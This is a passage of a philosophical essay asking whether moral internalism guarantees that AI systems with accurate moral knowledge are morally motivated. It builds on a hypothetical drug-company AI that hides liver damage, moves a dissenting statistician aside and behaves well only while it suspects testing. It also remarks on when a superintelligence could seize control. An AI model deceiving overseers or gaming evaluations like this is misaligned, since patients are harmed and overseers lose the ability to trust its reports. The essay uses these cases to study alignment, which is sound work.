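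If she keeps both figures, she has to assign at least 60 percent to the system judging without being moved, which leaves at most 40 percent for strong internalism. If she insists on strong internalism, she has to change at least one figure. She can raise the 30 percent to at least 90, lower the 90 percent to at most 30, or move both until they meet in between. Any of these changes would make her consistent, and strong internalism doesn't determine which one she should make.

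Someone who is 90 percent sure that her neighbour is a widow and 30 percent sure that the neighbour's husband is dead has the same problem, and she would solve it by looking at her evidence. Suppose she thinks the neighbour is a widow because the neighbour has been wearing black, and doubts that the husband is dead because she thinks she saw him on Tuesday. She should then become less sure that the neighbour is a widow. It would be bizarre to conclude from the black clothes and the meaning of "widow" that the man she saw was probably dead. If she had instead seen an official record of the death, she could reasonably become more sure that the husband was dead.

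The optimist about AI raises her probability for M. The reply from Bostrom and Dung implies that she should instead lower her probability for J, because that probability is based on the system's accurate moral answers, and a system without moral motivation could give the same answers. Those answers are evidence of K. They can still make J somewhat more likely by ruling out ignorance of morality.

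Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a strong internalist considers 100 systems an AI might be before she asks it anything. Ten make moral judgments and are moved by them, 30 have excellent predictive moral knowledge but are unmoved, and 60 are unmoved and know little about morality. She then asks the AI some hard moral questions, and its excellent answers rule out the 60 ignorant systems. Of the 40 that remain, ten make moral judgments. Her confidence that the AI makes moral judgments (J) should therefore rise from 10 percent to 25 percent, and so should her confidence that it is morally motivated (M).

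More questions of the same kind won't change her estimate, because the remaining systems all answer equally well, and three of them are unmoved for every one that judges. To become 90 percent sure that the system judges, she would need other evidence that is 27 times as likely if the system judges as if it is unmoved. If she had thought that moral knowledge rarely occurs without moral motivation, she would have imagined far fewer than 30 unmoved experts at the start. But then her optimism would come from that opinion about minds, which an externalist could share.

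An externalist can consistently keep the original figures of 90 and 30 percent. An internalist who lowers the first figure will, like the externalist, be 30 percent sure that the system is morally motivated (M). The two would disagree about J but agree about M, which patients have more reason to care about.

### What would count as evidence that a system judges?

We can learn something new from a necessary connection if we can establish its first half independently of the second. Someone who counts three straight sides on a flat field knows, without measuring, that its angles add up to 180 degrees. If we could establish J in the same way, strong internalism would let us infer M. We would need evidence that is more likely if the system judges than if it merely has K, and that we could collect without first finding out whether the system is moved.

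When a friend says seriously that she ought to visit her mother, we expect her to feel some inclination to go, because we have a lifetime's experience of how moral talk and motivation go together in human beings. An AI system may have learned to talk about morality by predicting what people write, so we can't assume that the same words come with the same motives.

Better moral answers won't provide the evidence, because AI models already give good ones. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases that captured 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in rubrics written by humans. The paper treats how this kind of performance relates to genuine competence as a further philosophical question. Even models' explanations call for some caution, since *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 models it covered chose actions that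 didn't fit their stated justifications.

The philosopher Joshua May has worked with researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere on a plan for more demanding tests. According to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, May distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). The tests would give a model unfamiliar cases and vary the details. The model's answer should depend on whether a lie to one's spouse is part of a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

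Such tests could show that a model hasn't just memorized its answers, but the drug system could pass them too. People care about liver damage and not about the colour of the pills, so a system has to respond to the damage and ignore the colour to forecast their opinions accurately. A system that judged would therefore be about as likely to do well as one that only forecast people's opinions.

Other proposals require more than good answers. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an agent that reliably gives correct moral verdicts by following rules from outside shows only that it conforms to morality. Lu would credit an AI with an ethics of its own if it could derive moral principles for itself, intended to follow them, and revised them when it found them inconsistent. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, also denies that a machine makes moral judgments just because engineers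 trained it to predict human ones. For Sparks, making a moral judgment involves stepping back from what one wants, asking whether it would be good, and caring about the answer enough for it to affect what one does.

The drug system might derive principles and remove inconsistencies if that helped it predict what people would condemn. It might also write a thoughtful essay on whether it is good to sell the medicine. But it would still fail Lu's requirement that it intend to do right, and Sparks's requirement that its answer affect what it does. Those requirements are the useful ones here, but checking whether a system meets them means checking for M.

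A strong internalist can't show that a system really judges from its moral answers alone, because the drug system can give the same answers. She also has to rule out that the system is an unmoved forecaster, which means showing that it is moved. Once she has shown that, she has already established M and doesn't need internalism to establish it.

*Psychopathy and internalism* (2016) suggests a possible way around this by considering whether moral judgment might be a natural kind, a category that exists independently of our theories, as water does. If so, researchers could identify moral judgments by a criterion that favours neither internalists nor externalists, and then check separately whether motivation accompanies them. By one leading criterion of this sort, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not entirely absent. The paper concludes that psychopaths aren't counterexamples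 to internalism, but that internalism can't explain their moral deficits.

A criterion like this might one day give us independent evidence that a machine makes moral judgments. But if a system met the criterion and its moral judgments did not motivate it, an internalist who had adopted the criterion would have to give up either the criterion or strong internalism. If researchers checked for motivation and found it every time, that would be good evidence of a reliable connection between moral judgment and motivation, but the evidence would come from their checks, and an externalist could accept it too.

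Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concludes that we can't presume an AI will be moral because it is highly intelligent, and that we will have to work out its goals directly. He counts an outcome as an agent's goal if the agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The drug company could test its system this way by giving it many invented trial results that show liver damage, and varying how much a warning would reduce sales and how easily anyone could discover an omission. If the system cared about patients, it should report the damage every time. If it cared only about sales, it should report the damage only when leaving it out would hurt sales more.

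This wouldn't settle the matter, because a system that suspected a test would have a reason to report everything until the test was over. It is also extremely hard, as Milevski points out, to show that someone has no motivation at all to do something. People misreport their motives, and psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, strongly or persistently a person acts, which reveals little when the person doesn't act. So if a real system hid the liver damage, an internalist could still say that it judged this to be wrong, but that its interest in sales outweighed a slight moral motive. The internalist might be right, but the company should still not let the system write the safety reports.

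## Is there a reading of internalism that would constrain behaviour?

Many internalists would reject the comparison with widows. "Widow" is a label for women in a certain situation, and nobody expects to learn much about a woman's nature from it. These internalists think that judging an act wrong is a state of mind that by its nature motivates whoever is in it, much as being in pain makes a person want the pain to stop. If they are right, Dung's reply that internalism only determines which agents count as making moral judgments may address only the weakest form of the view. A claim about the nature of a mental state might well imply how a mind in that state would behave.

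### Parents, planets and inspiring beliefs

Tresan (2008), in *Metaethical Internalism*, separates the two ideas with a pair of sentences that look almost the same.

> Necessarily, parents have children.
>
> Parents necessarily have children.

The first is true, because a person without a child wouldn't be a parent. The second is about the particular people who are in fact parents, and it is false. Your mother and father could have stayed childless and would still have been the same two people.

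In the true sentence, "necessarily" applies to the whole claim, so philosophers say it has wide scope, or is *de dicto*. In the false one, it applies only to what the parents themselves are like, so it has narrow scope, or is *de re*. Internalism can be read either way. On wide-scope internalism, we don't call a state a moral judgment unless motivation accompanies it, though the same state could exist without motivation under another name. On narrow-scope internalism, the state itself could not exist without motivation.

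Björklund and colleagues explain the wide-scope reading with another of Tresan's examples. Necessarily, a planet orbits a star. This isn't because planets have a special nature that forces them into orbit, but because we don't call something a planet unless it orbits a star. If a passing star pulled Neptune out of the solar system, Neptune would still exist and have the same mass, but it would no longer be a planet in this sense. (Astronomers do speak of "rogue planets", so actual usage may be looser than the example assumes.)

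Tresan suggests that the concept of a moral belief might work like the concept of an inspiring belief. Joe, for example, believes that God loves him, and this gets him out of bed cheerfully every morning. Inspiring beliefs necessarily inspire, in the wide-scope sense, but Joe could have had the same belief and stayed in bed. Similarly, a tourist map is named for the people who use it, unlike a world map, which is named for what it depicts. Perhaps we call some beliefs moral because of their role in guiding action.

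If the wide-scope reading is correct, the complaint about labels fails. The drug system could share an honest doctor's belief about hiding liver damage and lack only the motive that accompanies it in her. An internalist would then refuse to call the system's belief a moral judgment, and this would be a point about classification, as Dung thinks.

### The internalist fallacy

Tresan says philosophers often overlook the wide-scope reading and so take internalism to reveal more about moral judgments than it does. He calls this the internalist fallacy. His main example is the argument that moral judgments aren't beliefs because internalism is true. This doesn't follow on the wide-scope reading, because a moral judgment might be an ordinary belief that moves people only with the help of a separate desire, and we might call it a moral judgment only when that desire is present.

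Someone who infers from internalism that moral knowledge would motivate a machine makes a similar mistake. She treats the necessary link between moral judgment and motivation as a power of whatever the machine has learned, when the necessity may come entirely from our concept of a moral judgment.

She might reply that the evidence for internalism supports the narrow-scope reading. Much of that evidence is our reluctance to credit unmoved people with moral beliefs. Tresan discusses Simon Blackburn's claim that someone with a settled, cold unconcern for his duties is paying lip service to them, and uses moral words only to label what other people think good. Tresan also discusses James Dreier's community of "Sadists", who apply a word to the acts we call right, such as helping people and being honest, but find those acts repellent. Most of us would hesitate to translate their word as "right".

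Tresan agrees that this reluctance is strong and that it supports internalism. But the wide-scope reading is enough to explain it. If we call a belief moral only when a suitable motive accompanies it, we will refuse to call the Sadists' beliefs moral. Similarly, we don't call a belief inspiring if it doesn't inspire the person who holds it, and nobody concludes from this that some beliefs can't exist without inspiring people.

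We would expect the same reluctance if the narrow-scope reading were true, so it doesn't count against that reading, but it can't be the reason for preferring it. Some philosophers appeal instead to experience, because seeing that an act is cruel and wrong can feel like being repelled by it. Tresan answers that experience shows us what is the case, not what must be, and that it may be too coarse to distinguish a belief that is itself a motive from a belief accompanied by one. Michael Smith's argument from people who change their minds about abortion doesn't rely on reluctance or introspection, but it establishes at most a reliable connection between moral judgement and motivation.

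### Ridge's objections to the wide-scope reading

The philosopher Michael Ridge thinks the wide-scope reading gets beliefs wrong. Suppose Maya believes that eating meat is wrong and has some motivation to avoid it. Then she loses the motivation, but her belief doesn't change. A wide-scope internalist has to say that it is no longer a moral belief. Since a belief that eating meat is wrong is plainly a moral belief, the internalist also has to say that it is no longer a belief that eating meat is wrong. But the internalist accepts that the belief hasn't changed, so it should still be a belief that eating meat is wrong.

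Maya's belief raises this problem because being about the wrongness of eating meat seems to be what makes it the belief it is. Neptune doesn't raise it, since Neptune's identity doesn't depend on its being a planet.

Blackburn had put a similar worry to Tresan, who accepted that moral beliefs are only contingently moral and tried to make this less surprising. Tresan thinks that even the car in your driveway is only contingently a car, though it seems obvious that it must be one. The same object could have come together by coincidence in a world without minds, and it would not have been a car there, since nobody would have intended it for driving. So our sense of what a thing must be can mislead us. This answers only part of Ridge's objection, because we don't identify cars by what they are about, as we do beliefs. Tresan's closer comparison is with beliefs about Superman, whose everyday name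 is Clark Kent. Many philosophers hold that someone can believe a man to be Clark Kent without believing him to be Superman, even though the two beliefs have the same content. If so, the words "the belief that" sometimes pick out more than content, and in moral cases they might also pick out a motive. Tresan admits that the Superman example is controversial. Ridge's objection makes the wide-scope reading less attractive but does not refute it.

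Ridge also objects that the wide-scope reading fits badly with many internalists' view that people who aren't moved by their own moral judgments are irrational. A man who judges that he ought to repay a loan but feels no inclination to do it seems to be failing by his own standards. If his judgment is an ordinary belief without the motivation that usually accompanies it, it is hard to say what the failure is. Joe wouldn't be irrational if his belief in God's love stopped inspiring him, though we would stop calling it an inspiring belief.

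Tresan says in a note that everything in his account also applies to the version of internalism about rational people, and that the concept of a rational being might secure the connection between moral belief and motivation. We would then not call anyone "rational" whose moral beliefs weren't accompanied by motives. The connection would still be necessary, but "irrational" would be just another label, so Ridge's complaint would still apply. The complaint doesn't affect strong internalism, because on that view there are no unmoved judges to call irrational.

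### What if the state itself could not exist without motivation?

If Ridge is right that internalists should adopt the narrow-scope reading, then a moral judgment is a state that by its nature includes or brings motivation, and no mind could be in that state without being motivated.

Suppose too that fear is a state of this kind, so that nobody can be afraid without wanting to get away. A zoologist watching gazelles might know what frightens them and predict to the second when they will bolt, without being afraid herself. Even if fear always involves the urge to escape, she can make her predictions using other states, such as beliefs about lions, wind direction and the habits of gazelles.

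The drug system could forecast moral opinion in the same way. Its beliefs about what people condemn, and why, may give it excellent predictive moral knowledge (K) without its ever entering the state that motivates an honest doctor. If narrow-scope internalism is true, motivation would come with that state if the system had it. The optimist still needs the premise that a system can have K only if it makes moral judgments (J).

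With this premise, moral motivation (M) follows on either reading of internalism. The readings differ in how we could learn that the premise is true. On the wide-scope reading, we would still have to establish M to establish J. On the narrow-scope reading, researchers might in principle discover that whatever produces a system's good moral forecasts is the same kind of state that moves honest people. That would be a remarkable discovery about how minds work, and internalism gives us no reason to expect it.

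If a machine made moral judgments, the narrow-scope reading, unlike the wide-scope one, implies that nobody could remove the motivation and leave the judgments intact. But this would protect the patients only if the machine needed those judgments for something. If it could forecast equally well without them, a company that wanted higher sales could remove both.

The narrow-scope reading may have no single state to describe. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, argues that both sides may have been wrong to assume that moral judgments form a distinct kind with some shared, essential relation to motivation. If some of a person's moral judgments motivate her and others don't, and both sorts are equally genuine, then strong internalism is false, and so is any general claim about the motivating nature of moral judgment.

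### Do judgments cause motivation directly?

Some internalists hold that a judgment and the resulting motivation are separate states, but that the judgment can cause the motivation without help from any further desire. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, defends this view for judgments about what one should do in general. He formulates it as a claim about psychological processes to avoid the wide-scope reading.

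Suppose you scrape your neighbour's car while parking, she asks whether you did it, and you judge that you should tell her the truth. Suikkanen thinks the judgment can itself make you want to tell her, if you have a general tendency to keep your beliefs and desires coherent. On the rival view, the judgment would have no effect unless you also had something else, such as a standing desire to do whatever you should.

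Suikkanen's argument for the direct mechanism begins with planning and cooperation. An early human who was tired, thirsty, hungry and in danger could not deal with everything at once, so it helped to work out what she should do first and to be motivated to do it. A group of hunters had to agree on who would find the animals, who would chase them and who would release the traps, the easy job that everyone wanted. Each hunter then needed to be motivated to do the agreed job. He therefore assumes that the ability to shape one's motivations by judging what one should do is an adaptation, and asks which mechanism natural selection was more likely to produce.

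Suikkanen borrows a comparison from biology. Some marine bacteria have to avoid oxygen. They could do this directly, with an oxygen detector, or indirectly, with something that guides them to deeper water, where there is usually less oxygen. The indirect method is less reliable because deeper water doesn't always have less oxygen. Similarly, a person whose moral judgments motivate her only through a separate desire to do what she should is unreliable whenever that desire is weak. The desire would have to be strong in nearly everyone and stay strong for life, and even hunger isn't that constant. People also fail to connect some of their thoughts. An owner whose business has been declining for three months may know that most such businesses fail and never conclude that his own probably will. The separate desire might fail to connect with the judgment in the same way. Since both mechanisms were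 available and would probably have used about the same energy, Suikkanen concludes that we probably evolved the direct one, perhaps with the indirect one as a backup. He presents this as modest evidence.

The part of the argument about planning carries over best to machines. An AI system that works out what it should do next and then does something else will be bad at its job, so developers have reason to train systems whose conclusions about what to do lead to action. But the drug system would need this link as much as an honest one would. If it makes judgments about what it should do at all, one of them is that it should leave the liver damage out of the report, and a direct link from that judgment to motivation would make it more reliable at selling the drug. Suikkanen explicitly leaves moral concepts aside, and the usefulness of acting on one's plans doesn't show that the plans will be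 moral.

The part about cooperation is more useful to the optimist, since fairness and promise-keeping help groups succeed. Developers could train AI systems in groups and reward them for cooperating, but the systems would learn to cooperate with whoever affected their reward, and that might not include patients. The worry about weak desires also doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI. Genes produce desires that vary from person to person, but copies of an AI model start out identical, so a strong desire in one is a strong desire in all of them. Developers may have trouble producing the desire they want, but Suikkanen's argument relies on a different difficulty.

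Even in humans, the causal view needs an exception for severe depression. In Alfred Mele's example, quoted by Suikkanen, a woman whose husband and children have died in a plane crash may still believe she is required to help her ailing uncle, but feel no motivation to do it. Suikkanen thinks it more plausible that she still holds this judgment than that she has lost it, so he accepts that judgments produce motivation only under certain general conditions, such as a tendency towards coherence.

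Ridge's own view is weaker still in one respect. In *Normative Judgment and Rational Requirements*, Orsi (2018) describes it as the view that first-person judgments about what one should do are necessarily *capable* of motivating without an independent desire. An agent could therefore make such a judgment without being motivated by it. Orsi rejects even this view, arguing that there could be intelligible agents whose judgments of this kind are not capable of motivating them.

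A causal version of internalism would make some difference to engineers. If they built a machine that made moral judgments and had a strong tendency towards coherence, they wouldn't have to give it a separate desire to be moral, because the judgments would be enough to produce some motivation. But they would still have to get the machine to make moral judgments, and training it to predict people's moral opinions might not do that.

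### Would an unmoved system be irrational?

Internalists who restrict their claim to rational people can say that the drug system makes moral judgments but is irrational. This changes how we describe the system but doesn't change the report. Whether a capable machine would be rational, and therefore motivated by its moral judgments, depends on what "rational" means.

If "rational" just means "moved by one's moral judgments", the claim that rational people are moved by their moral judgments is true but empty. Björklund and colleagues mention this danger, and they also describe philosophers who use a kind of moral perceptiveness as the condition instead. On that view, a person with enough discernment both sees what is right and is motivated to do it. We can easily imagine a superintelligence with this discernment, but also one that lacks it and still detects every feature of a situation that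 people care about.

Coherence is a more substantial test, and a superintelligence would presumably be very coherent. Smith thinks that to judge that you should tell the truth is to believe that a fully rational version of you would want you to tell it. In his view, someone who believes this but has no desire to tell the truth is incoherent, and a tendency towards coherence would give her the desire. But the drug system need not have this belief. If a better-informed and more coherent version of the system would still want sales, the system has no reason to believe that this version would want it to warn anyone. Smith also thinks that fully rational agents would all come to want the same things in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted at the start, but that is a much stronger claim than internalism and would need its own defence.

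Someone might instead define intelligence so that it includes good aims. Yudkowsky considers this response by imagining an agent that can build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star and collect its energy. Calling this agent unintelligent, or its aims unreasonable, would not change what it can do.

### Can a lone unmoved judge belong to a moral community?

Communal internalism holds that anyone who makes a moral judgment necessarily belongs to a community in which moral judgments generally motivate people, though the judgment need not motivate that individual. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* presents this view as a response to the moral cynic, who seems to be of perfectly sound mind and yet able to judge that he is required to do something without being moved to do it.

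Tresan compares moral judgments with money. Something counts as money only because people use that sort of thing to buy and sell, but a banknote that a shopkeeper frames and never spends is still money. Similarly, the cynic's moral judgments might count as moral because most people around him act on theirs.

In *Moral judgment purposivism*, Bedke (2008) tests this idea on whole communities. He starts with Joshua Gert and Mele's imaginary planet Alpha, where people have a strong inborn tendency to want to do what they ought. A catastrophe leaves everyone so listless that their moral judgments no longer move them. Bedke expects many readers to think that these people still make moral judgments, but he points out that the judgments evolved to guide conduct. So he invents another place without that history.

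In Amoralsville, a dictator severely punishes certain acts, most of which happen to be ones we consider wrong. People keep contracts and help those in need out of fear. Then they learn our moral vocabulary from our radio broadcasts. They correctly sort right acts from wrong ones, and talking about their obligations becomes a fad, but nobody there has ever had a moral motive. Bedke thinks that a lone amoralist among us can make moral judgments but that the people of Amoralsville cannot.

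Some possible AI systems resemble the residents of Amoralsville. A system might learn moral language from human writing, and behave well because training penalized it for behaving badly. What communal internalism implies about such a system depends on whether it belongs to our community or a separate one. If we count the drug system as one of us, it can make moral judgments without any moral motivation. If a thousand copies of it form their own community, none of them makes moral judgments. Each copy would write the same false report in either case. An optimist should find this version of internalism especially unhelpful, because it gives up the link she needed between an individual's judgment and that individual's motivation.

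Bedke compares moral judgments with hearts. A heart has the purpose of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to spread, and a defective heart that can't pump is still a heart. Similarly, he argues, a purpose of a moral judgment is to motivate the person who makes it, even if it sometimes fails to. He allows that design, as well as evolution, can give something a purpose. So engineers might design an AI's moral judgments to motivate it, and find that they didn't. On Bedke's view, we could call this a malfunction, but we couldn't use his view to predict how often it would happen.

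### Which forms of internalism conflict with the orthogonality thesis?

None of these readings contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky says that orthogonality "does outright contradict some possible forms of moral internalism", but he is referring to a stronger view, which he calls universalist moral internalism. On this view, it is part of the definition of rightness that knowing what is right motivates any entity that understands it.

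He recognizes that this isn't what most philosophers mean. He takes them to mean something like "if I call an act right, I am claiming, among other things, that it motivates me". Strong internalism differs from this too, because it concerns whether the person is moved, not whether she claims to be. But neither view implies that every mind that can predict moral opinion would be moved.

The universalist view conflicts with orthogonality only if a sufficiently capable predictor would have to possess the relevant kind of understanding. One response Yudkowsky lists to his unmoved paperclip maker is to deny that it truly understands goodness, even though it forecasts as well as anything could and no twist in its mind is needed to keep it unmoved. Someone who gives this response can accept the orthogonality thesis, and has reached Dung's reply by a different argument.

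Defining rightness so that nothing counts as right unless it would motivate everyone who understood it can't make the paperclip maker behave. If the machine understands as much as anyone and is unmoved, then nothing meets the definition and there are no moral truths. Yudkowsky mentions that some people might accept nihilism in response to such a machine, though he thinks this would be a mistake.

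He also argues that mathematicians can already specify ideal agents with any goal they like. An agent given the goal of making paperclips would keep pursuing it whatever it learned. This is a strong argument against the view that every possible mind with enough knowledge is moved. But these agents need vast computing power and are larger than their environments, so a defender of the universalist view could claim only that any capable mind we could actually build would be moved.

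That retreat gives us a claim about behaviour. If predictive moral knowledge required moral motivation, training the drug system to forecast moral opinion would make it at least slightly reluctant to hide the liver damage, and engineers could not remove that reluctance without making its forecasts worse. On a milder version, also on Yudkowsky's list, systems without moral motivation can exist but must have some defect that makes them less capable. They would therefore fall behind at something we could measure apart from morality, such as designing drugs or running a company. Häggström's version makes the strongest prediction. If it applied to this kind of knowledge, a sufficiently intelligent drug system would report the liver damage, however many sales the company lost.

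## Could a system know enough about morality to be dangerous without being moved by it?

The drug system needs to know a good deal about morality to hide the liver damage. It has to foresee who would object, what they would do, and what sort of report would make them suspicious. An optimist might doubt that any system could learn this much without coming to care, at least a little, about the people it was studying. If she is right, unmoved systems are impossible, or at least rare, because of how minds work, however we define "moral judgment".

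### What predictive moral knowledge contains

Predictive moral knowledge (K) includes forecasts of what people will condemn, reward or resist, and rules for classifying acts as people would. If moral realism is true, it may also include correct answers to moral questions.

A planner that can predict what people will do can work around them. The drug system might predict that a hospital pharmacist who sees two patients with jaundice will report them, that the regulator will ask for the raw data if the summary looks too clean, and that a young statistician will resign rather than sign the report. It can then move the statistician to another project before the results arrive. The system has to know that she would think the report dishonest, but it doesn't have to agree with her.

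These forecasts can be subtle. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes years of informal polls in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan. About 80 percent of his students say you should pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. About 75 percent say you shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this would also kill one person to save five. Some psychologists attribute the difference to a gut reaction against using muscular force. Railton therefore invented a case without force, in which you beckon to a man across the track so that he steps in front of the trolley and his body stops it. Between 60 and 70 percent still say you shouldn't. But 70 to 90 percent approve when you wave five workers off the track and a bystander follows the same gesture into the trolley's path.

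Railton also asked the students how each act would affect their trust in a roommate who had done it. Most would trust the roommate less for pushing the man or beckoning to him, but the most common answer for pulling the lever or waving was that their trust wouldn't change. Railton suspects that students judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, though he calls the polls only suggestive. A planner that had learned this pattern could choose, from several equally harmful plans, the one that would least reduce people's trust in it. For example, the drug system might adopt a general rule about which symptoms to count that excludes the liver cases as a side effect, because deleting them one by one would make it look callous.

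Rules for sorting acts would let the system pass as conscientious. It could screen thousands of marketing emails for anything an ethics committee would dislike, or write the company's code of conduct. A short list of principles wouldn't be enough, because, as Railton points out, principles don't settle what counts as a harm in a particular case, or when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. People seem to learn such things only through long experience, and a machine would need a large body of learned patterns to do as well.

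Railton thinks machines might learn such patterns from examples, as they have learned much of the structure of language. An intelligent system might translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" and reject "Where are the snows of previous years?" as flat-footed without feeling any nostalgia, but it would need to know which phrase sounds nostalgic to us.

Knowing the correct answers to moral questions would help a planner if people tend to discover moral truths over time. Suppose companies ought to warn patients about even very small risks, but most people don't yet think so. A system that knew this could expect public opinion to change and courts to become harsher, and it might advise a company to settle old claims cheaply before that happens. It would be using a moral truth as information to save the company money. Its advice would be equally good whether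 or not we said the system had judged that it ought to warn patients.

### Does predicting people require comprehending moral truths?

In response to the argument from internalism, Bostrom argued that an agent might plan flawlessly but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. The strongest objection to this reply uses his own definition of intelligence, which includes skill at prediction.

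1. People resist large plans that harm them, so a system can carry out such a plan only if it can predict what they will do.
2. Moral truths guide much of what people do, so nobody can predict people accurately without comprehending those truths.
3. Whoever comprehends moral truths is motivated to act on them.
4. So a superintelligence would not carry out large plans that harm people.

If this is right, a machine could not be very good at exploiting us, although one with no interest in humans could still be very good at counting sand. The argument does not depend on a special notion of wisdom, and it would rule out the systems that people worry about most.

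The claim that a dangerous system must be able to predict people has exceptions that even its defenders should concede. A system wouldn't need to predict people if the effects of its plan were too slight for anyone to notice, if people would notice only when it was too late to act, or if the system were so powerful that nothing people did could matter. The first two exceptions are narrower than they look, because hiding a plan usually requires knowing what people watch for, and even a slow, gentle campaign of persuasion depends on predicting people. The third oddly suggests that we should build superintelligence while humans still run the world, because it would then have to learn about us to gain power. If we had already handed everything over to simpler machines, a later superintelligence could perhaps take control without understanding us.

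None of these exceptions covers the drug system, which depends on doctors continuing to prescribe the medicine. The argument also works only if moral motives outweigh the system's other goals, but its second and third premises have a more basic problem.

People act on their moral beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. To predict what a crowd would do at a seventeenth-century witch trial, you would need to know what the crowd believed about witches and the punishment they deserved. The moral truth about witch trials would be a poor guide. Where people do respond to moral truths, knowing those truths could help you predict their behavior, just as knowing where the ice is thin helps you predict the routes of experienced skaters. But you could also learn to predict people's behavior by observing it, as you could learn the routes by watching the skaters.

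The argument also relies on two meanings of "comprehend". If comprehending a moral truth includes being moved by it, the third premise holds, but the second becomes the claim that nobody can predict people accurately without being moved by what is right. The fact that moral truths guide people doesn't show this. If comprehending a moral truth means knowing it well enough to use it in forecasts, the second premise is more plausible, but internalism no longer supports the third, because internalism applies to sincere first-person verdicts and a forecaster may not have made any.

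### Could only someone who cares apply moral concepts to new cases?

The optimist's best answer is that accurate prediction does require being moved, at least for some concepts, such as cruelty. Cruel acts include pulling the wings off a fly, joking about a shy guest's stammer, and sometimes leaving a letter unanswered. These acts have nothing obvious in common except that they matter to someone who is concerned about whoever gets hurt. A person without that concern could memorize a list of cruel acts but might not know how to continue it. The philosopher John McDowell is well known for raising a worry of this sort about evaluative concepts.

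If this is right, the drug system would do well on familiar cases but make mistakes on new ones, where a dangerous planner most needs to be accurate. Railton's point that principles don't determine how they should be applied gives the worry some support, since it means the system couldn't avoid these mistakes just by applying a rulebook.

But an outsider doesn't seem to need the concern to extend the list. An atheist historian may be able to predict which of ten new cartoons believers will find blasphemous, even though none of them seem blasphemous to her. The optimist can reply that the historian probably reveres something, such as her parents' graves, and draws on that reverence to imagine how believers will react, whereas an AI may have no concern of its own to start from.

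Railton's account of empathy suggests how an AI might know enough about morality without being moved by it. He thinks that an artificial system could simulate other people's states without reliving them, if it became skilled enough at modelling those states from behaviour and gave intrinsic weight to other people's goals when it made decisions. A forecaster needs the modelling skill, but it is hard to see why it would also need to give other people's goals intrinsic weight, which is close to what this report calls moral motivation (M). A chess player predicts her opponent's moves by working out the best moves for Black. She reasons from Black's goal as well as she can, then uses the answer to beat him. The drug system could similarly work out what someone who cared about patients would say about an unfamiliar case.

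This is a reason to doubt that forecasting requires concern, but not a proof that it doesn't. The chess player keeps her simulation of her opponent separate from her own choices, but a system that had learned to simulate millions of caring people might not. If it didn't, we would expect its forecasts to get worse when engineers removed its concern for others. Engineers could test this, and internalism doesn't imply either result.

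### Do moral and non-moral learning develop together?

Entanglement is the claim that a mind cannot, or cannot easily, become highly capable without also becoming responsive to moral considerations. Railton defends a version of it, suggesting that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, responsiveness to ethical considerations could be a deep feature of highly intelligent machines, and hard to remove without damaging the rest of their intelligence.

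Railton's main model is the human infant. The people around an infant are the most important part of her environment, so she has to predict them, which she can't do well if she sees everything from her own position. By nine months, infants can work out what others are trying to do. In their second year, they spontaneously help a stranger who is failing at a task, without any reward. Three- and four-year-olds will resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it unduly harmful or unfair. Children who are better at modelling other minds tend to get on better with their peers. Railton adds that an infant has to trust people before she has evidence that this is wise, because otherwise she would never get the experience she needs to learn whom to trust.

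He finds some support in adults too. When people make ethical judgments, they rely heavily on brain regions they also use to remember, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking, though he warns that it is too early for a definitive picture. Psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others, contrary to their cool and clever image in popular culture.

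This is good evidence that humans use many of the same mental abilities to learn about people and about ethics, but it is weaker evidence about machines. An infant has to cooperate with the people who feed her, so being kind to them is useful from the start, as is predicting what they will do. A language model can learn from a vast written record of people cooperating without depending on anyone's goodwill. The psychopaths' deficits might also be separate effects of whatever caused their condition, in which case a machine could lack moral motivation and still have excellent impulse control.

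Railton discusses a harder case for his view, that of highly Machiavellian people who are quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from being able to build and sustain one, and that no known human community consists mainly of such people. A fleet of self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if the cars shared their data than if each used its data to gain an advantage over the others.

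Railton may be right that a world of Machiavellians would do little science. But the drug system wouldn't have to build a scientific community, because it would start with ours. If many copies of it needed to cooperate, they could share data with one another and still deceive the patients. Railton himself compares advanced AI to governments and corporations, which have extraordinary problem-solving ability and goals that may differ from ours. We benefit from dealing with them partly by negotiating and by building institutions that hold them in check, which we would have little reason to do if their intelligence had already made them good.

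Railton offers his view mainly as advice about how to develop AI. He wants machines to learn as apprentices and partners, with curiosity and a default willingness to cooperate. He speculates that superintelligent machines would see that humans are more valuable as partners than as servants, especially if we had let the machines "grow up socially". Dung reads him as saying that superintelligence would bring moral abilities by default but not necessarily. That claim is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but pessimists can't dismiss it for that reason, because if true it would still make a dangerous superintelligence unlikely.

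Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to today's language models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from text that people wrote. The argument relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. Even someone choosing a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, with no exact way to weigh them all. These factors interact, so the number of outcomes to evaluate grows explosively. Heylighen thinks that language models use human values to select what to focus on, and that an intelligence separated from such values would face more possibilities than any computer could examine.

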